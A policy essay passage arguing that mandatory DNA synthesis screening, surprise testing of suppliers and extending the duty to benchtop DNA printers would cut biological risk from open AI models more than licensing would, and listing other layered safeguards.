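Screening is now much weaker than it could be. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. AI may also make screening harder. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned, although once patched it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Screening is voluntary in much of the world. A 2024 US rule required federally funded researchers to buy only from firms that screen,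 but it didn't apply to privately funded buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it.

A government could fix much of this by requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders, testing suppliers without warning, and extending the duty to makers of machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. This would probably reduce the risk from open models more than any licence could. Legitimate researchers would face some delay, but the firms that already screen have shown that screening is commercially viable.

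DNA screening cannot stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a freezer, and it is irrelevant to attacks that use poison gas or target power grids. Other safeguards exist for other kinds of attack, such as restrictions on the ingredients of chemical weapons, guards on fissile material, and manual controls that keep a water plant running when its computers fail. If a pathogen got past all the safeguards, people would depend on early detection in sewage, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which work equally well against unplanned epidemics.
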